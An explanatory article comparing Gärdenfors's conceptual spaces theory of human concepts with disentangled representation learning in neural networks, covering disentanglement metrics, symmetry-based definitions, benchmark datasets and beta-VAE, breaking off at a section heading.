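# Disentangled representation learning and the search for human-like quality domains in neural networks

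## What is a quality domain, and how do properties differ from concepts?

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning in which neural networks are trained to identify the separate factors behind their data, such as the colour, size and position of an object in a picture, and to represent each factor in its own part of the network. Conceptual spaces theory is a theory of human concepts from cognitive science. It represents things as points in a space, with similar things closer together, and the meaning of a word such as "red" as a region of that space. Both are based on the assumption that the large amount of sensory input can be reduced to a modest number of meaningful variables, and that these variables fall into groups. In conceptual spaces theory such a group is called a domain, and colour is the standard example.

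Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Lund University, has worked on the theory since about 1990 and set it out at length in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). He places it between two older ways of modelling the mind. Symbolic models treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols by rules, and connectionist models treat it as activity spreading through a network of neuron-like units. *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (Gärdenfors, 2004) argues that for many purposes the symbolic level is too coarse and the connectionist level too fine-grained. In his view, the main thing symbolic models lack is a way to represent similarity. A program can store the words "orange", "yellow" and "blue", but nothing in the words makes orange closer to yellow than to blue. A conceptual space represents this similarity as distance, with orange nearer to yellow than to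 blue.

### Dimensions and domains

A quality dimension is one way in which people can judge things alike or different. Temperature, weight, pitch and hue are examples, and each has a shape. Weight is a half-line that starts at zero. Pitch runs along a line from low to high, but tones that share harmonics also sound alike, so a note most resembles its octave, then its fifth, then its fourth. Some dimensions are not lines. For example, Gärdenfors counts the family tree of species as a dimension, with distance measured by the length of the path between two branches, which puts whales nearer to rats than to fish.

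Colour has three dimensions. Hue forms a circle, running from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. Saturation runs from grey to vivid, and brightness from black to white. Colour scientists often draw the three together as a spindle, wide in the middle and pointed at the ends, because very dark and very light colours vary little in saturation.

Two dimensions are integral if we cannot give an object a value on one without giving it a value on the other. Hue, saturation and brightness are integral because nobody can see a shade of red without seeing it at some saturation and brightness. Pitch and loudness are also integral. Hue and weight are separable, because a person who lifts a suitcase in the dark can judge its weight without judging its hue. Psychologists also test for integrality in the laboratory, and often find that it is a matter of degree.

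A domain is a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all other dimensions. Hue and saturation alone are not a domain, because brightness is integral with them. Hue, saturation, brightness and weight are not a domain either, because weight is separable from the other three. A single dimension, such as weight or age, can be a domain if no other dimension is integral with it. Linguists often use the word "domain" more loosely. Gärdenfors and Löhndorf distinguish dimension-based domains from part-whole relations, such as that between a wing and a bird.

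### How the grouping changes similarity

A conceptual space consists of one or more domains together with a measure of distance. An object is a point in it, that is, a list of values with one entry for each dimension. The further apart two points lie, the less similar the objects, and Gärdenfors uses the formula

similarity = e^(−c · distance)

where c is a positive constant that sets how fast similarity falls away.

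There are two common ways to combine several differences into one distance. Euclidean distance is the length of a straight line, found by squaring the differences, adding them up, and taking the square root. City-block (or Manhattan) distance is the length of a walk along a grid of streets, found by adding the differences. Gärdenfors uses Euclidean distance within a domain and city-block distance between domains, based on experiments on how people judge similarity. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2018) combines the two in one formula, which takes the square root of the weighted sum of squared differences in each domain, multiplies it by the domain's weight, and adds up the results. The weights depend on context. A painter arranging a still life presumably gives colour more weight than a cook does.

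Two fruits might differ by 3 in hue, 4 in saturation and 2 in sweetness, with every weight set to 1. Hue and saturation both belong to colour, so together they contribute √(3² + 4²) = 5 to the distance. Sweetness belongs to taste and contributes 2, so the fruits are 5 + 2 = 7 apart. If each dimension were its own domain, the distance would be 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. With c = 0.1, the similarity is about 0.50 at a distance of 7 and 0.41 at a distance of 9.

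The grouping can even reverse which of two things is the more similar. Add a third fruit with exactly the colour of the first, but 8 units sweeter:

| Grouping of the dimensions | First to second fruit | First to third fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and taste as two domains | 5 + 2 = 7 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
| Every dimension alone | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | 0 + 0 + 8 = 8 |
| Everything in one domain | √(9 + 16 + 4) ≈ 5.4 | √64 = 8 |

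The second fruit is closer to the first when colour and taste are treated as domains, but the third is closer when every dimension is treated separately. Only the grouping of the dimensions differs between the two cases. A conceptual space therefore requires more than a list of the right dimensions, and a system could have every dimension that people have and still differ from them in which things it treats as similar.

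Johannesson's experiments in *The Problem of Combining Integral and Separable Dimensions* give the mixed rule some direct support. Calculating a separate distance for each group of dimensions and then adding the distances generally described people's ratings better than any single rule for the whole space, except when the stimuli were so alike that people confused them.

### "Red" and "apple"

Ordinary logic treats both "red" and "apple" as predicates that are true of some objects and false of others. Gärdenfors thinks this hides a real difference, and his 2000 book gives one criterion for properties, such as "red", and another for concepts, such as "apple".

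Under Criterion P, a natural property is a convex region of a single domain. A region is convex if every point between any two of its points is also in the region. A disc is convex, for example, but a ring or a crescent is not. If two shades count as red, any shade between them must count as red too.

Under Criterion C, a natural concept consists of regions, usually in several domains, plus a weight for each domain (its salience) and information on how the regions correlate. "Apple" has regions in the domains of colour, shape, taste and texture, and some of these domains matter more than others for calling something an apple. Bechberger and Kühnberger give bananas as an example of correlation, since their colour and sweetness go together. A property is the special case of a concept with a single domain. In language, adjectives typically name properties and nouns typically name concepts.

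A concept lets a hearer infer more about an object than a single property does. Someone who learns only that a hidden object is red knows something about its colour but almost nothing about its taste. If they learn that it is an apple, they can guess its colour, shape, taste and texture, and use information about one to refine their guess about another.

The word "natural" excludes concepts that are logically possible but that nobody uses. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald anyone has seen so far is as grue as it is green, yet nobody expects future emeralds to be blue. In a space of colour and time, the region for "grue" jumps from green to blue at the chosen date, so it is not convex, and criterion P excludes it. Gärdenfors conjectures that all colour terms in natural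 languages name convex regions, even though languages divide the colour circle differently, and he cites Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's 1969 survey of basic colour terms as strong support. The examples that American English speakers accept for each vowel also form a convex region when plotted by the two frequencies that mainly distinguish vowels.

### The dispute over convexity

Gärdenfors's main argument for convexity starts from prototypes. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people find some members of a category more typical than others. For example, they find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Suppose each colour word has a prototype, or best example, in colour space, and people assign every other colour to the nearest prototype. This divides the space into cells, forming a Voronoi tessellation, and with Euclidean distance every cell is convex. The scheme also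 requires little memory, since a person has to remember only the prototypes.

In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, Hernández-Conde accepts that convex regions are efficient but denies that this shows concepts are convex. Prototypes alone require only that a region be star-shaped, meaning that a straight line from the prototype to any member stays inside the region. Convexity also requires Euclidean distance, which the evidence supports only approximately. City-block and Euclidean distance come from the same general formula, with exponents of 1 and 2 respectively. In a 1972 experiment by Handel and Imai, the best exponent for integral dimensions was 1.7, which is close enough to 2 for many purposes but not to guarantee convex cells. He argues that even a perfectly Euclidean space would not guarantee convexity. A person who has met hundreds of dogs and only a handful of foxes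 might lean towards "dog" in doubtful cases, and that bias can curve the border between the two regions.

He also gives everyday examples. Apples may be red or green, and the colours between those include orange. Swans are black or white, but not grey.

Gärdenfors replied in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces* (2019) that his critic had mistaken a prediction for an axiom. If convexity were guaranteed, it would have no empirical content, and the many ways it might fail show how open the theory is to refutation. He denies that the swans are an actual failure, because colour is not part of what makes a bird a swan. If someone found a yellow bird that was otherwise like a swan, people would call it a swan, as European explorers did with the black swans of Australia.

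The point about prediction is fair. The answer about swans is less convincing, because it requires a rule for deciding which domains belong to a concept before anyone checks whether the regions are convex. Without such a rule, a defender can drop any domain where the region isn't convex.

Hernández-Conde also objects that if researchers classify dimensions as integral when the Euclidean rule fits them, they cannot then cite integrality as a reason to believe in the Euclidean rule. Gärdenfors accepts that researchers classify dimensions this way, but says he never meant integrality as a reason. He treats the Euclidean fit as part of the definition, since it is one of several criteria psychologists use to decide that dimensions are integral. "Integral" therefore has at least two tests: whether a thing can have a value on one dimension without having a value on the other, and whether the Euclidean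 rule fits the distances. It is an open question whether the tests always agree.

For concepts that span several domains the difficulty is of another kind. Bechberger and Kühnberger take the concept "child" in a space of age and height, two separate domains. Between domains the rule is city-block, and under that rule the points "between" two others fill a whole rectangle with the two at opposite corners. The only convex regions are therefore rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. But a rectangle that holds both small toddlers and tall twelve-year-olds also holds a two-year-old who stands 1.60 metres. The correlation between age and height, which criterion C asks for, has dropped out of the geometry. Their remedy is to ask only for star-shaped regions, and they say candidly that they know of no psychological data in favour of it. (Criterion C in its wording of 2000 does not actually contain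 the word "convex". Bechberger and Kühnberger include it when they restate the criterion, and so do some of Gärdenfors's own later versions.)

Most of the evidence for convexity comes from single domains. Colour is by far the best case. Gerhard Jäger's analysis of colour terms across the world's languages found their regions convex with negligible deviations. Igor Douven had people classify vessels of varying height and width as vases or bowls, and almost all their answers were consistent with convex regions in a space of shapes. "Vase" is a noun, but the experiment tested only shape. There is much less evidence that a whole concept such as "dog" is convex across all its domains, even though such nouns are the clearest examples of natural concepts.

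Convexity alone is too weak to pick out natural concepts, since "neither black nor white" may be convex, as "red" is. Douven and Gärdenfors (2019), in *What are natural concepts?*, propose instead that natural concepts are the cells of an optimally designed similarity space, with few enough concepts to remember but enough to be informative. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, think this whole approach describes "cognitive sparseness" rather than naturalness, because it cannot distinguish natural kinds from fictional ones.

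### Where dimensions come from

Gärdenfors doubts that quality dimensions all have a single source. Some seem to be innate or to develop very early, especially the sensory dimensions and ordinary space, since an animal with a poor sense of where things were would not have survived long. He uses an argument from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine that at least some dimensions must be innate, because a creature to which all stimuli were equally alike could never form a habit, and so could never begin to learn.

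Children then learn additional dimensions. In experiments in the tradition of Jean Piaget, small children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass until they are about five. Three- and four-year-olds also confuse high with tall, and big with bright. The psychologist Linda Smith described this development as differentiation, in which a child starts with a sense of overall similarity and then learns to distinguish particular kinds of similarity. This is the part of Gärdenfors's account closest to what disentanglement researchers want from a network.

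Culture supplies some dimensions too. Some societies treat time as circular, and others hardly treat it as a dimension at all. A timeline with exact intervals is useful mainly to people who have to plan and coordinate with one another. Gärdenfors also cites the psychologist Jennifer Freyd's suggestion that neat dimensional structure may arise because people have to share what they know. If so, the neat spaces that researchers recover from vocabularies may reflect the needs of communication more than how a brain would organize information on its own.

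Science introduces dimensions of its own. Newton separated mass from weight, a distinction the senses barely support, and people have to learn to think in terms of mass. In his mechanics, eight numbers completely describe a particle: three for position, one for time, one for mass and three for force.

Gärdenfors allows that these sources can overlap. Cultural dimensions are also learned, and many innate ones need early experience to fix their exact geometry. If he is broadly right, a program trained only on images or only on sounds has a reasonable chance of finding the sensory dimensions, but a lower chance of finding the others, because they depend much less on sensory input.

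A related distinction is between phenomenal and scientific dimensions. Phenomenal dimensions describe how things seem to a person or an animal, and psychologists find them by measuring judgements. Scientific dimensions belong to a theory of the world, and physicists or engineers find them with instruments. The two can differ greatly. If a sound engineer filters the lowest frequency, the fundamental, out of a rich tone, listeners still hear the pitch of the missing frequency. The mismatch is greater for colour. Physically, light is a mixture of energies at many wavelengths, and the psychologist C. R. Gallistel, whom Gärdenfors quotes, warns that "red", "green" and "blue" do not translate straightforwardly into those terms. Gärdenfors wants phenomenal dimensions for explaining human thought and word meanings, but expects robot builders to use scientific ones, such as the delay of a radar echo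 or the pressure on a gripper.

### Factors, latent variables and subspaces

In 2004 Gärdenfors thought the main obstacle to applying his theory was not knowing the relevant dimensions. Psychophysics had worked out the geometry of only a few perceptual domains, and even shape was only roughly understood. Neural networks might help identify these dimensions, because they learn their own variables from data.

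A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels is made up of 12,288 numbers, three for each pixel, which a network might reduce to ten. If the network can rebuild the picture fairly well from those ten numbers, they must contain most of the information that distinguishes one picture from another.

Suppose a program drew the pictures, choosing a hue, a size and a position for a single fruit in each one. These are the generative factors, the variables that researchers assume helped produce the data. Researchers know them exactly when a program drew the pictures, but have to hypothesize them for photographs. A latent variable is a number inside a model that is not directly observed and is meant to stand for a factor. Ideally, one of the network's ten numbers changes only with the fruit's hue, another only with its size, and so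 on. Researchers then call the representation disentangled, meaning that separate parts of it represent separate factors, though their formal definitions differ.

The parts need not be single numbers. A network might store one number equal to hue plus size and another equal to hue minus size. Neither number is the hue, but their sum is twice the hue, so anyone who knows to add them can recover the hue. The hue lies along a direction in the representation. A subspace is a set of one or more such directions that a researcher can read or change as a unit.

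Factors of variation resemble quality domains. A drawing program can change a fruit's colour without changing its size, much as a person can judge the colour and ignore the size. In a well-organised network, colour would have its own subspace. The property "red" might be a region in that subspace, while the concept "apple" would need regions in several subspaces and the correlations between them. A domain corresponds to a subspace rather than a single number because colour, for example, has three dimensions. A method that allows only one number per factor will have to split colour into several factors.

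Generative factors resemble quality dimensions, but one difference reflects the distinction between scientific and phenomenal dimensions. Generative factors describe the process that made the data rather than how people judge it. For example, many drawing programs specify a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue light. A network that recovered those three amounts perfectly would have the true generative factors of its pictures but would still lack hue, saturation and brightness as separate variables.

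## When does a representation count as disentangled?

Researchers agree on the general aim of disentanglement but not on an exact definition. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, informally described the aim as separating the factors that jointly produce the data while keeping the information about them. In a photograph, these factors include light sources, object shapes and surface materials, which interact so that a shadow across a chair can look like the edge of another object. A network that learns only to name objects may ignore the lighting, and then nobody can recover the lamp's position from its representation. Because it is hard to know in advance which factors later tasks will need, the paper recommends separating as many as possible and discarding as little information as possible.

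*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual way to make this more precise, which is that a change in one factor should change one part of the representation. A part can be a single coordinate (one latent variable) or a subspace. The choice hardly matters for a factor such as weight, but only a subspace can hold a whole domain such as colour.

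Researchers have not agreed on when a representation counts as disentangled. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) found general agreement that a latent variable should encode at most one factor, but disagreement about whether several latent variables may encode the same factor. Most of the recent methods at the time, and most scores, assumed that they may not, while many other methods allowed it.

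### The DCI scores

In 2018 Eastwood and Williams proposed scoring disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI) separately. Disentanglement is high when each latent variable captures at most one factor. Completeness is high when each factor is captured by a single latent variable. Informativeness is high when the representation as a whole contains enough information to recover the factors. Confusingly, researchers also use "disentanglement" for all three together, as *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) notes.

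To calculate the scores, researchers must know the true factors, so they usually use computer-generated images. They first train a probe, a separate model that predicts each factor from the latent variables, and then measure how much each prediction depends on each latent variable. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) uses R_ij for the importance of latent variable i in predicting factor j, scaled so that the importances for each factor add up to 1.

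With K factors and L latent variables, the scores are:

- **Disentanglement** of latent variable i: D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij, where P_ij = R_ij / Σ_k R_ik is the share of the latent variable's total importance that goes to factor j.
- **Completeness** for factor j: C_j = 1 + Σ_i R_ij log_L R_ij.
- **Informativeness** about factor j: I_j = 1 − the probe's expected error in predicting it.

A share of zero adds nothing to the sum. D_i is 1 if latent variable i matters for only one factor, and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall disentanglement D is the average of the D_i, weighted by each latent variable's total importance. Overall completeness and informativeness are unweighted averages over the factors.

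Suppose the factors are hue, saturation, horizontal position x and vertical position y, and a network has four latent variables. The first two each depend half on hue and half on saturation, and the other two encode x and y purely:

| Latent variable | Hue | Saturation | x | y | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| z₂ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| z₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| z₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

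Since log₄ ½ is −½, the score for z₁ is 1 − ¼ − ¼ = 0.5. All four latent variables have the same total importance, so D is the unweighted mean of their scores, 0.75.

If we count hue and saturation as one factor, colour, there are three factors. z₁ and z₂ then matter only for colour, so every latent variable scores 1, and so does the whole representation. The same network therefore counts as three-quarters disentangled when the listed factors are dimensions and perfectly disentangled when they are domains.

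Completeness, by contrast, rises only from 0.75 with four factors to (0.5 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.83 with three, because colour still takes up two latent variables. A domain with several dimensions can therefore get the maximum completeness score only if the scorer also treats its latent variables as a group.

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) raises a separate objection to the use of entropy, the quantity that the logarithms calculate. It argues that a latent variable should score well if it reflects one factor well and all the others equally poorly, and that DCI can give such a variable a low score. For example, a latent variable with 70% of its importance on hue and 10% on each of the other three factors scores only 0.32. One that divides its importance equally between hue and saturation scores 0.5, though it is a much less pure measure of any single factor.

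A well-organised representation can also get a low disentanglement score. In the earlier example of a network that stores hue plus size and hue minus size, each number is equally important for both factors, so D is 0, even though each factor has its own direction. Eastwood and colleagues make the same point about linear mixtures in general, and add a score called explicitness. They train probes of increasing complexity and measure how quickly the error falls to its minimum. Explicitness is 1 if the simplest probe already does as well as any other. If informativeness and explicitness are both 1 and the simplest probe is linear, the latent variables contain the true factors up to an invertible linear mixture. These two scores are therefore much more relevant than D to someone looking for subspaces.

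### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed a score that needs no probe. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor they find the latent variable with the most information about it and the one with the second most, and take the difference. The mutual information gap, or MIG, is the average over all K factors:

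MIG = (1/K) Σ_j [I(best; v_j) − I(second best; v_j)] / H(v_j)

Here v_j is a factor, I is mutual information, and H(v_j) is the factor's entropy, or total uncertainty. Dividing by the entropy keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Chen and colleagues subtract the second-best value for two reasons. If the factors are rotated relative to the latent variables, as when one variable encodes hue plus size and another encodes hue minus size, several latent variables will each contain a fair amount of information about the same factor. And if one latent variable already captures a factor reliably, it is redundant for others to encode it too. They state the assumption behind this explicitly, which is that in a truly disentangled model only one latent variable is related to each factor. Researchers still use the score, for example in *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026).

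The table below compares the mixed representation above with one that stores hue in z₁ and saturation in z₂. It assumes that the latent variables determine the factors exactly, that z₁ and z₂ are equally informative in the mixed case, and that hue and saturation each supply half the information about colour.

| Representation | Factors on the list | D | C | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation mixed | Hue, saturation, x, y | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
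| Hue and saturation mixed | Colour, x, y | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Hue and saturation separate | Hue, saturation, x, y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hue and saturation separate | Colour, x, y | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

With colour as one factor, the two representations get identical scores. That is reasonable, since both keep colour apart from position. But neither can reach 1 on completeness or MIG, because those two scores are highest when each factor has a single coordinate. A researcher who chose models by MIG would be selecting against domains. (Locatello and colleagues also found that the various scores do not always agree in practice, a matter for a later section.)

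### The symmetry-based definition

Higgins and colleagues, then at DeepMind, took their definition from physics, where the study of symmetries has been very productive. A symmetry is a transformation that changes some aspects of a thing and leaves others unchanged. Moving an apple from a table to a bag, for example, changes its location, but it is still an apple. Higgins and colleagues asked which transformations the world allows and how those transformations change the representation, rather than which variables produced a picture.

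Their main example is a grid world with a single object that can move left, right, up and down, and change colour in steps around a circle of hues. If it moves off one edge of the grid, it reappears at the opposite edge. The transformations form a mathematical group, so applying any two in succession gives another transformation in the set, and each has an inverse that undoes it. The group splits into three subgroups, one for horizontal moves, one for vertical moves and one for colour changes.

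Write w for a state of the world, f(w) for the network's representation of it, and g for a transformation. A representation is disentangled with respect to a given split of the group if it meets three conditions:

1. Each transformation of the world has a counterpart that acts on the representation.
2. The counterparts match, so that f(g·w) = g·f(w). Moving the object and then encoding the picture gives the same result as encoding the picture and then applying the counterpart of the move.
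3. The representation divides into subspaces, one for each subgroup. Each subgroup changes its own subspace and leaves the others unchanged.

In a linear disentangled representation, each counterpart must also be a linear map, meaning multiplication by a fixed matrix. This should make it easier for an agent to learn what its actions will do.

The definition does not limit the number of dimensions in a subspace or specify its axes. Higgins and colleagues say that a colour subspace could use red, green and blue as its axes, or hue alone. So a network that stores the amounts of red, green and blue light can have a colour subspace. In this respect the definition suits quality domains much better than completeness or MIG does.

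### Why a hue circle needs two dimensions

Hue is a single quality dimension, but one number cannot represent it without a break because the dimension is a circle. If ten hues are numbered 0 to 9 around the circle, each step adds 1 until the last, which jumps from 9 back to 0. Any way of laying the circle out along a line puts two neighbouring hues at opposite ends.

A linear map on a single number cannot step through all ten hues, because it can only multiply the number by a constant a. Ten steps around the circle must return every hue to where it started, so a¹⁰ = 1, and the only real solutions are 1 and −1. The number therefore either never changes or flips between two values, which can distinguish at most two of the ten hues. Adding a constant at each step does not remove this limit.

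In two dimensions the problem disappears. Hue number c out of N becomes the point

(cos(2πc/N), sin(2πc/N))

and each step rotates the point by 360/N degrees, or 36 degrees for ten hues. Rotation is linear, and ten rotations of 36 degrees make a full turn. The grid world has three circular factors, counting its two wrapped axes of position, so its linear representation uses six dimensions. Size is simpler. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with circles for movements and straight lines for changes of scale.

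The plane that contains the hue circle can also represent saturation as distance from the centre, with grey in the middle, as in many colour charts. The number of dimensions in a subspace therefore need not equal the number of quality dimensions it represents, since the plane has two dimensions whether it represents hue alone or both hue and saturation.

A hue circle stored in two coordinates scores very low on the mutual information gap (MIG) because both coordinates carry almost the same amount of information about hue. Tonnaer (2023), in *Linearly Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representations and their Out-of-Distribution Behaviour*, notes that in general MIG favours one dimension per factor, while linear symmetry-based representations often need two or more.

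Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce such circles. Higgins and colleagues trained a standard disentangling network on pictures of their grid world, with shades of grey in place of hue. It learned roughly one number for each factor and didn't capture the wrap-around. In *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) gave a similar network four latent variables, the number a linear representation requires for a world with two wrapped axes of position. The network used only two of them.

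Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, turned the linear definition into a score. For example, a network could encode pictures of one object in ten known hues, and each code could then be rotated back by the number of steps between its hue and red. If the representation is linearly disentangled, all ten codes land on the same point. The score is the average squared distance of the rotated codes from their mean, so zero is best. The common methods they tested mostly did not learn linearly disentangled representations, but methods designed to do so succeeded, using labels for a limited number of transformations.

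A perfect score does not guarantee human-like similarity. Each step in hue must rotate the code by the same angle, but that angle can be several times larger than 36 degrees. If each step rotates the code by 108 degrees, all ten hues still have distinct codes and the representation meets every condition of the definition. But each hue is then closer to the hue three steps away than to its immediate neighbour. Distance in a conceptual space represents dissimilarity, so this geometry would be wrong for colour.

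### Which transformations belong together?

The definition depends on how the group is split into subgroups, and a group may split in more than one way. Horizontal and vertical moves can count as two subgroups or as one subgroup of changes in position. A representation that mixes x and y within a two-dimensional subspace is entangled under the first split but disentangled under the second. The DCI example has the same ambiguity. Higgins and colleagues see the choice of split as an advantage, since different tasks may need different levels of detail.

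Some valid splits are unhelpful. Suppose the grid has as many columns as there are hues. One subgroup could move the object one step to the right and advance its hue by one step at the same time, while another changes only the hue. Together these produce every combination of horizontal position and hue, so the split is valid. Its second subspace would store hue minus horizontal position, a variable similar to Goodman's "grue" with position in place of time. Higgins and colleagues assume that the structure of the world determines a natural split and suggest that agents could discover it by acting, but they leave finding it to future work.

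Other splits that look natural turn out to be impossible. Rotations in three dimensions seem to divide into rotations about three axes. But turning a book a quarter-turn about one axis and then about another leaves it in a different position from the same turns in the opposite order. The subgroups of a split must not interfere with each other like this, so all three rotations have to share one subspace. (Bouchacourt and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2021 that, as Tonnaer explains, drops the separate subspaces and can handle such cases.)

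The symmetry-based definition and the test for integral dimensions both identify variables that resist separation, but they can give different results. Changing hue and then saturation gives the same colour as changing them in the opposite order, so the symmetry-based definition would allow them to have separate subspaces. Yet people perceive hue and saturation as integral. The definition can accommodate a colour domain if someone supplies it, but it does not explain why hue belongs with saturation rather than on its own.

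### Can a network learn symmetries from still pictures?

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues argue that a learner cannot discover how actions change a world from still pictures alone. In their support, consider two worlds where each action moves an object to the next of three hues. The hues cycle in the order red, green, blue in one world and red, blue, green in the other. Both worlds can produce the same still pictures, so a learner can't tell from them which order is correct. It needs transitions, each consisting of a picture, the action that followed, and the picture after it.

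The proof treats the hues as an unordered set. When hues are finely graded, though, pixel values give some evidence of their order, since orange is closer to yellow than to blue in its amounts of red, green and blue light. A learner can use this evidence only by assuming that a single step changes the picture a little. That assumption may be sensible, but it doesn't come from the pictures. The objection also concerns how to learn a symmetry-based representation, so it doesn't affect the definition.

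To test the idea, they trained a network on about 15,000 transitions in their wrapped grid world, and it learned a matrix for each of the four moves. The learned matrices came very close to the ideal rotations, but the experimenters had built the two separate subspaces into them. When the network had to learn each matrix in full, it still found linear counterparts for the moves but mixed x and y together, so the earlier separation had come from the built-in structure rather than from interaction.

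Real environments also contain actions that are not symmetries. Eating an item may be irreversible, and a second object in the grid breaks the symmetry whenever the first comes near it. In *On the learning and structure of symmetry based disentangled representations*, Painter (2022) reports learning linear disentangled representations without labels for which action took place.

### What the standard datasets count as factors

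The scores depend on a list of factors, so it matters who wrote the list. Two of the standard datasets consist of computer-generated pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, one for each combination of factor values. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) has 737,280 pictures of a flat white shape on a black background. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018), usually called Shapes3D, has 480,000 pictures of a solid object in a coloured room.

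| Domain | Factors in dSprites | Factors in Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour (white only) | Floor hue, wall hue and object hue (10 values each) |
| Position | x and y (32 values each) | None |
| Size | Scale (6 values) | Scale (8 values) |
| Shape | Shape (square, ellipse or heart) | Shape (4 kinds) |
| Orientation | Rotation through a full circle (40 values) | Angle from −30° to 30° (15 values) |

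The domains in the left-hand column are an approximate match. Shape, for instance, is a domain with its own dimensions, and "square" and "heart" are closer to properties (regions within that domain) than to values on a dimension. Orientation is also less uniform than it appears in the list, because a square looks the same after a quarter-turn but a heart does not.

dSprites has separate factors for x and y position. They belong to a single domain by the test for integral dimensions, because an object in the picture can't have a horizontal position without a vertical one. A network that stored position along a rotated pair of axes would score lower on disentanglement and MIG, even if it kept position perfectly separate from everything else.

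Colour, with its dimensions of hue, saturation and brightness, best illustrates a domain, but neither dSprites nor Shapes3D can be used to test whether a network groups these dimensions as people do. The colour in dSprites never changes, and Shapes3D has no factor for saturation or brightness.

Shapes3D also has the opposite problem, since it splits one human domain, colour, into three factors. Floor hue, wall hue and object hue are separate factors in the program that generates the images, because each can change without the others. But people use the same colour domain for floors, walls and objects, and "red" means the same region of colour space in each case.

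A network can score perfectly on Shapes3D without anything like this shared domain. Suppose it stores floor hue in one latent variable and wall hue in another, with the second scale running backwards. Each latent variable still predicts exactly one factor, so reversing the scale doesn't change the disentanglement, completeness or MIG scores. But the number that stands for a red floor no longer stands for a red wall, so comparing the two numbers directly doesn't show whether the floor and wall match.

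## How do beta-VAE and related methods look for separate factors?

The methods in this section train a network on unlabelled pictures, without the list of true factors that the scores in the previous section require. They use an objective that should lead the network to give each factor its own latent variable. Most of them modify the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013).

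### The variational autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns a picture into a short list of latent variables, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. A VAE adds noise between the two. Each training step works like this:

1. For each latent variable, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.
2. The program draws a random value z = μ + σε, where ε is noise from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).
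3. The decoder turns the drawn values into a picture.
4. The program measures how badly the rebuilt picture matches the original, and how far the encoder's distributions are from a fixed distribution called the prior.
5. It adjusts both networks slightly to reduce the two quantities together.

The prior is usually a standard normal distribution for each latent variable, independent of the others. The distance from it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures in nats how much one probability distribution differs from another. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) For one latent variable and one picture it is

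KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

This penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. A latent variable with those values for every picture is pure noise and tells the decoder nothing about the picture. For the variable to carry information, its mean has to vary from picture to picture or its noise has to shrink, and either change raises the penalty.

### What beta changes

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied this cost by a constant, β. Training maximises

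E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the picture, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution and p(z) is the prior. The first term is the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original picture, so it measures how well the decoder reconstructs it. With β = 1, the objective is the same as the ordinary VAE's.

Suppose a latent variable has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for some picture. Its KL divergence from the standard normal prior is ½ (1 + 0.25 + 1.39 − 1) ≈ 0.82 nats. With β = 4, the penalty is 3.27 nats. Training will therefore keep a latent variable informative only if, averaged over the dataset, it improves reconstruction by more than β times its KL divergence.

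A larger β leads to a more compact code but often to blurrier pictures. The best value depends on the dataset. Higgins and colleagues used 4 for dSprites, 20 for faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. If β is too low, the latent variables mix factors because the training objective does little to discourage it. If β is too high, the code has too little capacity for all the factors, and they get mixed again. They suggest choosing β with a score that requires some labels, or by looking at how the decoded pictures change with each latent variable. Both approaches require some human judgement about what counts as a factor, even though the method is nominally unsupervised.

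The noise also affects which pictures end up close together in the code. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, point out that a noisy value drawn for one picture may fit another picture better. This mistake adds least to the reconstruction error when the two pictures are similar, so training tends to put similar pictures at neighbouring points. They tested this on pictures of a blurred dot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE used four latent variables and its code had sudden jumps, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two and its code changed smoothly. However, similarity here depends on pixels, whereas in a conceptual space it depends on people's judgements.

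### Splitting the cost into three parts

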